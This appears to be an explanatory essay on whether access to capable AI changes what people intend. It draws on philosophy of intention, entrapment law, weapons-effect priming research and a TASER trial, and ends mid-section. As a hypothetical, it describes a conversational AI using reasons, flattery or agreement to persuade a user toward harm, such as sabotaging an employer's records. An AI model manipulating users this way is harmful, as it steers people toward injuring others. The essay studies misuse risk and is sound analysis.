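# Does access to capable AI change what people intend to do?

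## What would it mean for access to a tool to change someone's intentions?

Research on AI misuse mostly starts from a person who already intends harm, and estimates how much further they get with an AI system than without one. A more basic question is whether access to the system changes what people intend. A capable tool might only help people carry out the aims they already have. It might also lead them to attempt things they had only wished for, or had never wanted. The question covers harmless ambitions as well as crimes. Someone with a coding assistant may finish an app sooner, or may start a business they would otherwise never have considered. Philosophers, psychologists, criminologists and judges worked on versions of this question long before chatbots existed, often in connection with guns, suicide and undercover policing.

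Suppose Owen, a warehouse clerk, loses his job and blames his manager. A few weeks later he gains access to an AI that can write software and plan a long task, and he uses it to destroy the firm's stock records. An investigator can find out that Owen did this with the AI, but those facts fit several accounts of how he came to intend it.

Perhaps Owen had decided on the sabotage before he opened the AI. He had bought a book on computer networks and was working through it, and the AI saved him two months. This is enabling, where the tool helps a person carry out an intention they already had. Or perhaps Owen, who cannot program, had often pictured the records vanishing but never thought of acting on it. Then he discovered that the AI could write the code, and he decided to go ahead. This is activation, where the tool turns an existing wish into an intention because the act now looks feasible.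 Or perhaps Owen wanted only an apology and his last month's pay, and came to want the firm's ruin while he was using the AI. This is goal change, where the tool leads a person to an aim, or a scale of aim, that they did not want before.

The histories differ in what Owen would have done without the AI. Under enabling, he would still have made the attempt, but more slowly and perhaps by another method. Under activation, he would have wished for the harm but not attempted it. Under goal change, he would not have had the wish. In the last two cases he is an entrant, a person who attempts a kind of harm only because a tool became available. Entrants increase the number of people who try, while enabling changes only how well people who would have tried anyway do. A risk estimate that counts only people with existing plans therefore misses all entrants.

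### Wishes, intentions and plans

A wish is something a person would like to happen but has not decided to bring about. An intention is a settled decision to do something, and it guides planning. The philosopher Michael Bratman did most to explain why an intention is more than a strong wish. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today but knows there is no time for both. It is rational to want both but a mistake to intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are correct. Bratman calls this requirement strong consistency. In his view, it applies because people form intentions in advance largely to coordinate with other people and with themselves at a later date.

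Beliefs about what is possible therefore affect intentions in a way that they do not affect wishes, though philosophers disagree about how strict this connection is. Donald Davidson held that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman held that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Bratman requires less than that, since he might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while suspecting that he will forget once he is on his bicycle. He even allows that a person could intend to stop there while believing that they will not, although this would ordinarily be irrational.

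On Davidson's view, Owen cannot intend the sabotage while he thinks it impossible, so gaining access to the AI makes it possible for him to form that intention. On Bratman's view, he could have intended it all along, though foolishly, and the AI removes a rational objection to doing so. Bratman's view also allows for people who set out to commit crimes they expect to botch. A better tool makes these people more able to succeed but doesn't change what they intend.

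Both views are limited in what they can explain. Most people with a grudge think revenge is possible but difficult, risky and likely to go wrong. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a lottery player with a one-in-a-million chance, who may badly want to win but who few philosophers would say intends to win. The example shows that long odds, like strict impossibility, can prevent someone from forming an intention, but it doesn't show how an intention strengthens as the odds improve from poor to fair.

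Bratman also argues that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, when he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. It is sensible to try for each target, since that raises his chance of hitting one, but it would not be rational to intend to hit each, because he knows that he cannot hit both. Similarly, when a tool makes it possible to attempt a project with an evening and a few typed requests, a person may try it without having decided to carry it through, and may decide later if the first steps work.

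### Perceived control

Psychologists treat the matter as one of degree. *Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) derives intention from attitude (how favourably the person evaluates the act), the subjective norm (the social pressure they perceive for or against it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult they expect it to be). The more favourable the attitude and the norm, and the greater the perceived control, the stronger the intention should be. Actual skills and resources help determine whether an attempt succeeds, and beliefs about them help determine whether the person forms the intention and how long they keep at it. If two people are equally set on learning to ski, Ajzen expects the confident one to persevere.

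Confidence does not produce intentions by itself, however. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, describe perceived control as a moderator: the effect of attitude and norm on intention depends on how much control the person perceives. Someone who finds sabotage repugnant does not start to intend it after learning that it is easy. On this theory, the number of entrants a tool creates should depend on how many people already want to act and lack only the confidence.

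The importance of perceived control also varies with the behaviour. Bosnjak and colleagues summarise one study of energy saving at work, in which perceived control was the strongest predictor of people's intentions to switch off lights and devices, and another of adolescent drinking, in which attitudes and norms were the best predictors. They also report three studies, on voting, household waste and energy use, in which people who perceived more control gave more weight to their own attitude and less to the views of others. If that pattern held for harmful acts, a tool that made people feel capable would also weaken the restraint that comes from other people's disapproval. Whether it would hold is very uncertain, because the more than 4,200 papers that had drawn on the theory by April 2020 cluster in health, the environment, business and education, which are very different from sabotage.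 Surveys that measure confidence and intention at the same time also cannot rule out the possibility that wanting to do something makes people feel more able to do it.

On both the philosophical and the psychological account, then, what people intend depends partly on what they believe they can do. A tool that greatly changes that belief would probably sometimes change their intentions too. How often this happens, and for which acts, is an empirical question.

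Whether an intention is new depends on how finely it is described, which complicates every attempt to find out whether a tool changed someone's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman takes plans to be partial at first. People settle on an end and fill in the means later, and a person who intends an end and believes that some step is necessary for it should come to intend that step. If Owen had already decided to wreck the records and now decides to do it with a script, he has a new intention in a trivial sense, but this still counts as enabling. Ajzen makes a related point about measurement. To predict donations to the Red Cross, researchers should ask whether people intend to donate money to the Red Cross, not whether they intend to donate in general or to help the Red Cross. For misuse, the sensible level of description is usually the kind and scale of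 harm, so a person who switches from one poison to another has changed method, while one who goes from targeting one victim to targeting a thousand has changed goal.

### Five routes from access to intention

Activation and goal change are outcomes, and a tool could bring them about in several ways.

The most obvious way is by making a goal seem feasible. Someone already wants to do something but has dismissed it as beyond their ability, and access to the tool changes their mind. Because this change depends on perceived control, a tool that people overrate should also lead them to make attempts, though not to succeed.

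A tool can also make someone aware of a new option. Owen cannot want or reject a form of sabotage he has never thought of, but he may learn of it from a list of things an AI can do. If the option serves a wish he already had, the result is close to activation, but if he wants it only after learning of it, his goal has changed. A written description of the option should have about the same effect as the tool itself, and removing the tool does not make him forget the idea.

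Priming works without deliberation. Exposure to a cue makes related thoughts or actions come more readily. For example, a 1967 experiment tested the claim that merely seeing a gun makes angry people more aggressive. If priming is real, it should work even when the person cannot use the object, and it should fade soon after the object is out of sight. It would more plausibly explain a blow struck in anger than a project lasting several weeks, unless the momentary impulse leads the person to settle on a plan.

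Using a tool may make a person feel less responsible for an act. Owen may have always had the skill but held back because he did not want to be the one who did it. If he can give a vague instruction and let software handle the details, the act may feel less like his own. Since this effect does not depend on ability, we would expect it to lead to new attempts at acts that were always easy, such as lying on a form.

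Finally, the tool may persuade. Unlike a rifle, a conversational AI can produce reasons, flattery or agreement, and so can directly change the attitude and the perceived norm. Only this route can readily create a wish where there was none. Persuasion may also lead someone to drop a plan.

The predictions below follow from the logic of each route and are not findings. Plain enabling appears first for comparison.

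| Route | Wishes | Attempts | After the person loses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling only | No change | Same people try, with more success | They look for another means |
| Feasibility (activation) | No change | Rise among people who had the wish but felt unable | Fall back, unless the person has kept the skill or the confidence |
| Noticing (activation or goal change) | General wish the same, or a new specific one | Rise for the particular act that came to notice | Persist if other means exist, because the idea remains |
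| Priming (brief activation) | Little lasting change | Rise for impulsive acts while the cue is present | Fade quickly |
| Lower moral cost (mostly activation) | No change | Rise among people who were able but had scruples | Fall back, unless the act has become a habit |
| Persuasion (goal change) | New or stronger, or weaker | Rise or fall, even among people with no prior wish | Persist as long as the new belief does |

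The last column is the most useful in practice. If people who lose a tool switch to another method, which criminologists call substitution, they probably had the intention independently of the tool. If they stop trying, feasibility, priming or moral cost is the more likely explanation. Persistence is harder to interpret because enabling, noticing and persuasion all predict it, so telling them apart requires knowing what the person wanted beforehand.

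### The line in entrapment law

American courts have had to draw a similar line for nearly a century, because undercover police officers supply people with the means to commit crimes. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a Prohibition agent posing as a tourist visited a factory worker in North Carolina and asked him for liquor. When the man said he had none, the agent brought up their service in the same army division during the First World War and kept asking, three to five times depending on the witness. The man eventually left and came back with half a gallon of whiskey, which he sold to the agent for five dollars. He was later sentenced to eighteen months. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a jury should have considered whether this was entrapment. Officers may "afford opportunities or facilities" for an offence, but they may not "implant in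 the mind of an innocent person the disposition" to commit it and then prosecute.

Entrapment law allows government agents to supply the means for a crime. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Russell* (1973), an agent gave drug makers an essential ingredient that was legal but hard to obtain. This was not entrapment, according to a digest of case law from NCJRS (1991), the US government's criminal justice library. The manufacturers were already in business, so the agent enabled something they already intended to do.

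The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned something nearer to goal change. Government agents, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal, sent a Nebraska farmer letters and surveys about sexual freedom and censorship for 26 months, then offered him illegal pornography depicting minors, which he ordered. The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that he was disposed to commit the crime by the time he placed the order, but found that the prosecution had failed to prove he was disposed to commit it before the agents first wrote to him. If the agents had simply made the offer and he had promptly accepted, his entrapment defence would probably have failed. By the same reasoning, a user's eagerness late in a chat log is poor evidence of what the user wanted before the conversation began.

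Justice O'Connor, dissenting, answered that Jacobson had received two chances to buy and had taken both. She also doubted that the majority's distinction would be workable, because a drug buyer could now claim that the seller's description was so tempting that it created the urge to try the drug. Her objection is a good one, and it also applies to the five routes. An attractive description of an option both makes people aware of it and persuades them, with no sharp boundary between the two.

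Judges have split most openly over activation. In the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a dentist and a farmer with a failing offshore finance business agreed to launder money for a customs agent who had answered their newspaper advertisement. *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth* (McAdams 2007) recounts that Chief Judge Posner's six-to-five majority acquitted them, although they were plainly willing, because they had neither the contacts nor the expertise and "had no prayer of becoming money launderers" without the government. Posner compared them to a man who would gladly counterfeit money but has no idea how, until agents buy the printer, hire the staff and leave him a button to press. Under Posner's reasoning, a would-be smuggler who lacks only a boat still counts as predisposed, because he can easily find one.

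For Posner, then, predisposition depends largely on what the person would probably have done if left alone, and the same test separates an entrant from everyone else. The dissenters thought willingness was enough, and McAdams notes that the Ninth Circuit later rejected Posner's requirement. The disagreement is about blame, so a theory of risk need not settle it. One can hold the counterfeiter fully responsible and still count his crime as one that would not have happened if he had been left alone. The entrapment defence also covers only inducement by government agents, so it would not help Owen if a company's chatbot had talked him into sabotage.

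### Terms for measuring the effect

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, how often and with what chance of success. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Most uplift studies give participants a goal and measure how far they get, so they can detect enabling but not activation.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to the tool at random. The groups then differ on average only in access, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of access. To detect a change in intention, the researchers would also have to let participants choose what to attempt.

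To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert results to a standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of people with and without the tool, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 puts the average person with the tool above about 69% of the people without it. Small values can still matter for rare acts. If hostility also follows a bell curve, about 13 or 14 people in 10,000 score more than three standard deviations above the mean. If only people above that threshold ever act, a shift of *d* = 0.1 across the whole population raises the number who might act to about 19 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the tool moves the most hostile people as much as everyone else, which an experiment on ordinary volunteers cannot establish.

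Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. It inflates the average effect size in published studies, which can show a sizable *d* even when the true effect is much smaller or absent.

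## Does the sight of a weapon make people more aggressive?

Priming is the easiest of the five routes to test, because an experimenter only has to put an object in front of someone and watch what they do next. Psychologists have mostly used guns. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first proposed the weapons effect, the hypothesis that the presence of a weapon makes people more aggressive even if they never touch it.

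*Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (Berkowitz and LePage, 1967) reports the first experiment, run at the University of Wisconsin while Americans were debating whether to restrict gun sales. Berkowitz and LePage thought it obvious that a gun makes murder easier for someone who already wants to commit it, which is an enabling effect. They asked whether the sight of a gun could also make an angry person more violent.

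Berkowitz had long argued that people commit many aggressive acts on impulse, in response to something in their immediate surroundings, rather than as a means to an end. In his view, anger makes a person ready to lash out, and a cue they associate with aggression triggers the act. An earlier dissertation gave him some support. Students who had just said twenty aggressive words aloud gave a peer stronger electric shocks than students who had said twenty neutral words, even though nobody had angered them.

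### The 1967 experiment

Each of the 100 male students believed he was in a study of stress with another student, who actually worked for the experimenters. He spent five minutes writing down ideas for improving a popular singer's image and record sales. His partner then supposedly graded the ideas in electric shocks, from one for very good work to ten for very bad, but the experimenters had fixed the grade in advance at either one shock or seven. The men who received seven reported being angrier.

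The student then went to the room with the shock machine to grade his partner's work in the same way. Some men found the shock key alone on the table. Others found a 12-gauge shotgun and a .38-calibre revolver beside it. The experimenter told half of these men that the guns belonged to the partner, who was using them in his own research, and told the other half that someone else had left them there. He told all of them to disregard the guns. A seventh group, all of whom had been angered, found two badminton racquets and some shuttlecocks, so that the experimenters could check whether any object would have the same effect. The racquet group had ten men, and each of the others had fifteen. The table gives the average number of shocks each group delivered.

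| On the table | Men who had received one shock | Men who had received seven shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Guns said to be the partner's | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns said to be someone else's | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing but the shock key | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | no such group | 4.60 |

Angry men gave, on average, between one and one and a half more shocks when guns were present. The average was 6.07 shocks for men who thought the guns were their partner's and 4.67 for men at the empty table. The standard deviation within groups was about 1.3 shocks, so this difference is a *d* of roughly 1.1, a very large effect given that the men were supposed to ignore the guns. Both gun groups gave reliably more shocks than the racquet group, but only the men who thought the guns were their partner's gave reliably more than those at the empty table.

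The men who had received one shock gave slightly fewer shocks when guns were present. When the experimenters averaged over angry and non-angry men, the guns made no reliable difference. The support for the hypothesis therefore comes from comparing how the guns affected the two groups. Berkowitz and LePage also timed the shocks, but this evidence was weaker. Angry men pressed the key for a total of about 2.8 seconds when the guns were their partner's and 2.1 seconds at the empty table, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

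The experimenters also discarded 39 other men, 21 of them because they suspected the partner. Discarding this many people can bias a randomised comparison if more of them come from some groups than from others. That could have happened here, because the main source of suspicion was the story connecting the guns to the partner, and only some groups heard it. According to the paper, the twelve discarded men who had been angry and had seen guns gave 5.83 shocks on average, while the eighteen who had been angry and had seen racquets or nothing gave 4.50. Including these men makes the averages about 5.9 shocks with guns and 4.6 without, so the discards do not explain the result.

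### Did the students guess what the guns were for?

A demand effect occurs when participants guess an experiment's purpose and act to fit it. A student who finds a shotgun next to a shock key could reasonably conclude that he is supposed to be aggressive. Berkowitz and LePage raised this objection themselves. They replied that none of the men had voiced suspicion of the guns, and that the men generally denied being affected by them. They also pointed out that men who were not angry had seen the same guns without giving more shocks. Finally, people disapprove of giving shocks, so a man who realised that the experimenter was measuring his aggression might well give fewer.

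These replies are reasonable but not conclusive. A man who has played along has little reason to admit it afterwards. Angry and contented students could also interpret the guns differently. A student who has just received seven shocks may think the experimenter wants him to retaliate, while one with a good grade has nothing to retaliate for.

Monte Page and Rich Scheidt pursued the objection in a 1971 article that called the weapons effect "elusive". According to Kennedy's encyclopedia entry *Weapons effect* (2024), they obtained the effect only with participants who were somewhat sophisticated, knew the purpose of the guns and felt little apprehension about the experiment. This is roughly what we would expect if the original students had been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

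Other attempts gave mixed results. *Effects of Situational Cues on Aggressive Behavior* (Engelhardt and Bartholow, 2013) lists four reports from 1974 to 1976 that reproduced the effect and two that did not, by Ellis, Weiner and Miller (1971) and by Buss, Booker and Buss (1972). Ann Frodi repeated the procedure in 1975 with 100 male high school students in Sweden, using a baby bottle in place of the racquets. According to Kennedy, the students who saw weapons were the most aggressive, but anger made no difference, whereas in the original Wisconsin study the effect appeared only in angry men.

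In *The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation*, the social psychologist Arlin Benjamin (2021) later looked for every published study that had tested the original prediction that guns raise aggression more in people who have been provoked. He found eleven, but five did not report the necessary statistics. Of the other six, three, including the original experiment, found a significant difference and three did not.

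Benjamin then applied a p-curve test to the three significant results. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. If an effect is real, the significant *p*-values should cluster near zero. If there is no effect and researchers have published only the results that were significant by chance, the *p*-values should be spread evenly or bunch just under 0.05. With only three values, the test could not distinguish the two cases. Benjamin saw little in the published record to suggest that the effect, as first proposed, could be replicated.

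In the most famous replication, in 1975, Turner, Layton and Simons had a man in a pickup truck stay still for twelve seconds after the light turned green, and they counted honking by the driver behind as aggression. Sometimes the truck had a military rifle in its rear window. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard checked the original article for his blog, Crystal Prison Zone, and found that the results were much less clear-cut than popular accounts suggest. Those accounts say that drivers honked more when they saw the rifle, which would be remarkable, since honking at an armed stranger is dangerous.

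In the first experiment, with 92 male drivers, honking increased only when the truck carried both the rifle and a "Vengeance" bumper sticker and a curtain hid the truck's driver. In the second, with 200 drivers, the rifle and sticker together increased honking among men in newer cars, decreased it among men in older cars and made no difference among women. Dividing drivers by sex and car age gives several chances to find a significant result by luck, and the two significant results for men went in opposite directions. Benjamin (2018), in *I'm so, I'm so unsatisfied*, adds that two later field experiments, one published and one not, failed to reproduce the increase.

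The effect appeared under different conditions from one study to the next: only in angry men, then regardless of anger, then in relaxed people who knew what the guns were for, then in men with newer cars. A real effect can depend on circumstances, but we would expect the same ones to matter each time.

### The first meta-analysis

In 1990 Carlson, Marcus-Newhall and Miller pooled the existing experiments in a meta-analysis. They concluded that aggressive cues in general make people more aggressive if they are already in a bad mood, but for weapons alone the average effect was close to zero. They thought two opposite effects were cancelling out. Participants who had guessed the hypothesis, or who worried about being judged, became less aggressive when they saw a weapon, while unsuspecting participants became more aggressive, by a *d* of about 0.3.

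This is nearly the reverse of the demand objection. Page and Scheidt found the effect in people who knew what the guns were for, whereas Carlson and colleagues thought that such knowledge suppressed it. Both claims could be true if people hold back because they worry about being judged, since Page and Scheidt's aware participants were also unworried. But when researchers sort participants by suspicion only after seeing how they behaved, they can explain away almost any null result. The 1967 data also fit the explanation poorly. More than half of the discarded men were discarded for suspicion, and among the angry men who had seen guns, those discarded gave as many shocks as those kept.

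Hilgard rebuilt part of the analysis from the published tables and reported the results on Crystal Prison Zone. He obtained a *d* of 0.26 for aggressive cues of all kinds, but only 0.05 for weapons alone, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.32. He could not reproduce the split by participants' suspicion, partly because the tables rarely recorded it. As far as he could tell, Carlson and colleagues had assumed that participants were naive unless a study reported otherwise. The experiments were also small, with a median of about 11 people per condition.

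This interval is so wide that the pooled experiments were compatible with a worrying effect, no effect or a protective one. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of 0.32 would raise the number of people hostile enough to act from 13 or 14 in 10,000 to about 37, while a shift of −0.21 would lower it to about 7. These numbers are not forecasts of violence, because the shocks that students give in a laboratory are a poor guide to who might kill.

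Experts also disagreed about how to read the evidence. Benjamin (2017) recalls in *Interlude* that two chapters in the same book from the early 1990s reviewed mostly the same studies but reached opposite conclusions about whether seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive.

### How a gun might prime aggression

After 1990, researchers largely stopped running behavioural experiments and studied aggressive thoughts instead. In the theory behind this work, memory is a network of linked concepts. Concepts are strongly linked if they have similar meanings, such as "hurt" and "harm", or if they often come up together, such as "shoot" and "gun". When a person recognises a gun, the concepts linked to it become easier to bring to mind. Some of these concepts belong to scripts, which are familiar sequences of action such as retaliation. If a stranger then shoves the person from behind, the gun and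 the pain together may be enough to make them see the shove as deliberate and hit back.

Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow (1998), in *Does the gun pull the trigger?*, tested the first step of this process with a reading task. Students saw a word such as "shotgun" or "rabbit" on a screen for 1.25 seconds. Half a second later they saw a second word, such as "assault" or "bloom", and read it aloud as quickly as possible while a microphone timed the response. If "shotgun" makes aggressive thoughts more accessible, students should start saying "assault" sooner after seeing it than after seeing "rabbit".

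Some words are easier to read than others whatever comes before them, so the researchers compared the difference in reading times between aggressive and nonaggressive words after a weapon word with the same difference after an animal word. After a weapon word, students began reading aggressive words 9 milliseconds faster than nonaggressive ones (682 versus 691 milliseconds). After an animal word, they began reading aggressive words 5 milliseconds slower. The priming effect is the gap between these two results, 14 milliseconds (*d* = 0.38). In a second experiment, which compared drawings of guns, clubs and swords with drawings of plants, the effect was 6 milliseconds (*d* = 0.29). The analysis included 32 students in the first experiment and 92 in the second.

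These effects are believable, because people generally read a word faster after seeing a related one. But they do not show that anyone became more hostile, since someone who reads "assault" slightly faster after "shotgun" may simply know that the two words go together. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the later steps from thought to behaviour, but still concluded that the mere presence of weapons can increase aggression in this way.

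Priming research has had the most trouble with those later steps. In a well-known 1996 study, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students who had worked with words related to old age walked more slowly afterwards. The effects were very large (*d* = 1.04 in one experiment and 0.79 in the other), but each experiment had only 30 participants. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) recounts that a 1998 study found nonsignificant effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and that a better-known attempt in 2012 failed to reproduce the finding. The original gun experiment also found a very large effect in very small groups, which is a reason to expect its estimate to be too high.

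Bartholow, Anderson and colleagues (2005) extended the theory in *Interactive effects of life experience and situational cues on aggression*. If guns prime aggression because of what they mean to people, hunters should react to them differently from nonhunters. The researchers first asked 58 male students to describe photographs of guns. Hunters distinguished hunting guns from assault guns (in this study, handguns and assault rifles) 96% of the time, while nonhunters did no better than guessing. Hunters also described hunting guns more favourably. In a reading task with 188 men, aggressive thoughts came to mind more readily for hunters after they saw pictures of assault guns than after pictures of hunting guns. Nonhunters showed the reverse, perhaps because many of them disliked hunting.

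The third experiment measured behaviour. Each man saw a picture of one gun, which stayed on a screen beside him while he played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each of the 25 rounds, he set the loudness and duration of the noise blast his opponent would hear after losing. The researchers counted how many of each man's blasts were in the top fifth of all blasts for loudness and duration combined. Among the 156 men they analysed, hunters gave more of these intense blasts after seeing an assault gun than after seeing a hunting gun. Nonhunters showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

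This result fits the theory, but it does not test the weapons effect, because every man saw a gun. Assault guns may have made hunters more aggressive, or hunting guns may have made them calmer. Laboratories also differ in how they score the noise game, and Benjamin worries that researchers can choose the scoring that suits them. But Bartholow and colleagues got essentially the same results when they counted only the top 15% or 10% of blasts.

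Even researchers who accept weapon priming do not think that aggressive thoughts must lead to aggressive acts. In the general aggression model, the most influential theory in this area, people can consider the consequences and restrain themselves. Engelhardt and Bartholow observe that this model fits so many outcomes that it is hard to derive a falsifiable prediction from it. They also describe a more testable theory, the situated inference model, in which a cue affects behaviour only when people mistake the thought it produced for their own natural reaction. A man who realises that the gun on the table is making him think about violence would discount the thought. This would explain why suspicion weakens the effect, if it does. It also implies that warning people about a weapon's influence should remove that influence.

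### The second meta-analysis

In September 2017, Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman, a psychologist at Ohio State University, published a second and much larger meta-analysis online. It covered 78 studies from fifty years of research, with 7,668 participants. On simple averages, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, aggressive behaviour and hostile appraisals (judgements that other people mean harm), but did not significantly increase anger.

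Hilgard asked for the data and found a mistake in how the authors had calculated effect sizes. In Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged*, he describes it as an innocent and common mistake that can happen when researchers combine several outcomes from one study. He told Kepes, who confirmed the error that weekend and reported it to the journal. On 15 November the editors published an *Expression of Concern* (2017). By then the authors were urging more caution about conclusions on behaviour, and they began redoing the whole analysis.

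Benjamin traced the error to the way the data had been entered into the software. In the corrected analysis, weapons still reliably primed aggressive thoughts and hostile appraisals, with moderate publication bias. For behaviour, publication bias was a more serious problem than the authors had realised. Results also varied so much between studies that different methods of correcting for bias gave different averages, so no single corrected figure for behaviour deserves much weight. Benjamin concluded that he could not say with any confidence whether weapons make people more aggressive, even when someone has provoked them.

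The evidence for the original claim about angry people is not much stronger. The meta-analysis found that effects tended to be larger in highly provoked participants, but Benjamin points out that this comparison combined thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Some corrections for publication bias also cast doubt on whether a strong effect in provoked people was real.

The Retraction Watch headline linked the correction to two retracted papers on violent video games, both with Bushman as corresponding author. Ohio State had found a co-author of one of them guilty of misconduct but found no evidence of wrongdoing by Bushman. Hilgard objected to the link in a comment below the article, writing that anybody could have made this mistake and that authors who voluntarily correct their work should gain in reputation for it. He is right that the retractions have no bearing on the weapons data. The corrected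 analysis itself gives reason not to draw a firm conclusion about behaviour, as one of its authors argues.

### Who ran the experiments

The finding that held up best is that weapons prime aggressive thoughts. But Benjamin (2024) notes in *Postscript to the Preceding* that nearly all the experiments on it come from Anderson, Bushman and their students and associates, a group he belonged to. They used very similar methods and almost always found significant results. He could name only one researcher outside the group who had built on its work and replicated the finding, in a 2016 master's thesis that apparently was never published in a journal.

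Researchers who favour a hypothesis tend to get results that support it, often without any dishonesty. Psychologists call this an allegiance effect. In *A weapons effect-related pet peeve*, Benjamin (2021) suspects, from some preliminary analysis, that it accounts for many of the findings that seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. If so, combining more studies from the same laboratories would not remove the bias, because the studies would share it.

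There are also negative results on priming, most of them not published in journals. In *Do weapons prime aggressive thoughts?*, Benjamin (2019) cites two experiments from a 1994 dissertation by William Deuser that found no priming, and he considers them well designed. He also lists a published 2016 experiment by Qian Zhang and colleagues that found no apparent effect. The journal later retracted that paper, and Benjamin now disregards all of Zhang's work on weapons, including results that agree with his own, because too many of the reported statistics are mathematically impossible.

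Defenders of the weapons effect read the evidence more favourably. *The Weapons Effect*, a book chapter, says the effect holds for males and females, for all ages, for provoked and unprovoked people, and even for toy weapons. Bushman makes a similar case in Science Trends' *The "Weapons Effect"*, citing a driving simulator experiment in which participants drove more aggressively with a gun on the passenger seat than with a tennis racket. This is better evidence than a reading task because it measures behaviour and includes a comparison without a gun. But the experiment had about 30 people in each condition, and Benjamin wants to see it independently replicated before relying on it.

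Bushman's largest experiments measured aggressive thoughts. He showed 470 American adults photographs of armed police officers, soldiers or criminals, or of plainclothes officers without guns. They then completed word fragments such as "KI_ _", which could become "KILL" or "KISS". People who had seen guns produced more aggressive words, whoever was holding the gun. A second experiment with 627 adults gave the same result, but found that photographs of Olympic shooters had no such effect. These samples are far larger than those of the 1970s, and the Olympic result suggests that the purpose of a gun matters more than its shape. But neither experiment measured aggressive behaviour, as PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019) points out. Participants who had just seen a picture of an armed criminal could also easily have guessed what sort of word the experimenter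 expected.

A large preregistered replication could settle much of this. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data, which prevents them from dividing drivers by the age of their cars after seeing who honked. In 2018 Benjamin called for large experiments across several laboratories, run by researchers with no ties to the existing group. Nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the 1967 experiment. When Benjamin looked again in 2021, he found no new study that tested the original prediction about behaviour.

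The closest available study is larger but tests a related effect. In *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020) asked 212 students to decide quickly whether a man in a picture was holding a gun or a shoe. The students responded by moving either a toy gun or a kitchen spatula. Holding the gun affected their speed and accuracy, but the researchers did not reproduce the effect on the measure of bias that their earlier experiments had reported. In those experiments, a gun merely lying in the room did not produce the bias. If the effect is real, it concerns perception and depends on holding the weapon.

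### What the effect would show about intention

Even if the 1967 result is correct in every detail, it shows little about whether a tool changes what people intend. The experimenter asked every man to grade his partner in shocks, and even the best grade was one shock, so the men chose only how many shocks to give. The experiment therefore could not test whether seeing a weapon makes someone decide to hurt another person.

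The extra shocks also seem unplanned. Berkowitz and LePage described impulsive aggression as relatively free of purposes and strategy, unlike an intention in Bratman's sense. The men gave their shocks within minutes of being provoked, and nobody checked later whether they still wanted to hurt their partner. Related research suggests that the weapons' influence would have been brief. Engelhardt and Bartholow describe experiments in which students who had seen words for alcoholic drinks recommended that someone who had criticised their essay keep a hand in painfully cold water for longer. The effect appeared only when the criticism was ambiguous, and it faded rapidly over fifteen minutes.

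At most, the experiment would show a brief form of activation, in which anger makes a person want to hurt someone and seeing a gun makes them act on that wish more strongly. That could still matter if the angry person can reach the gun. But giving someone extra shocks is very different from shooting them, and Benjamin has complained about lawyers who cited his work in a court brief on gun violence. He writes that even if the laboratory effect were solid, the behaviour involved is mild and gives no reasonable basis for conclusions about violence.

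The weak evidence for the weapons effect is not evidence against the other routes. The guns on the table gave the men no new ability, since they could not fire them and were supposed to ignore them. That makes the experiment a fairly clean test of priming, but it leaves out the ability to use a tool, which is the feature most likely to affect a person's plans. Testing the effect of that ability requires people who have a working weapon at hand, such as police officers carrying TASERs.

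## Does carrying a weapon change behaviour outside the laboratory?

A police officer who carries a TASER, a handheld weapon that disables people with an electric shock, can use it whenever she chooses. Having an AI system is more like carrying a TASER than like sitting beside a gun one cannot use. People who have a TASER or an AI system know that it works, have it for months at a time, and can count on it when deciding what to take on, even on days they don't use it.

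This comparison with AI access is closer but not exact. Other people can usually see a weapon and may react to it. A weapon also has few uses and cannot talk to its owner. Carrying one involves several of the five routes at once, because the carrier both sees the weapon and can use it.

The main problem with evidence from outside the laboratory is selection. People who choose to carry weapons may differ from others in their temper, their fears or where they live, and those differences could explain how they behave. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning weapons. They can hardly do that with guns, but one British police force let researchers do it with TASERs.

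### The City of London trial

The City of London Police patrols the capital's financial district. When it began giving TASERs to ordinary frontline officers, it let the Cambridge criminologist Barak Ariel and his colleagues study the rollout as an experiment. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly assigned a TASER-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one, according to the University of Cambridge. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents during the study.

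Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, report that officers carrying a TASER used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without one. Their unequipped colleagues used force 19% more often, and the increase across the whole police force was 23%.

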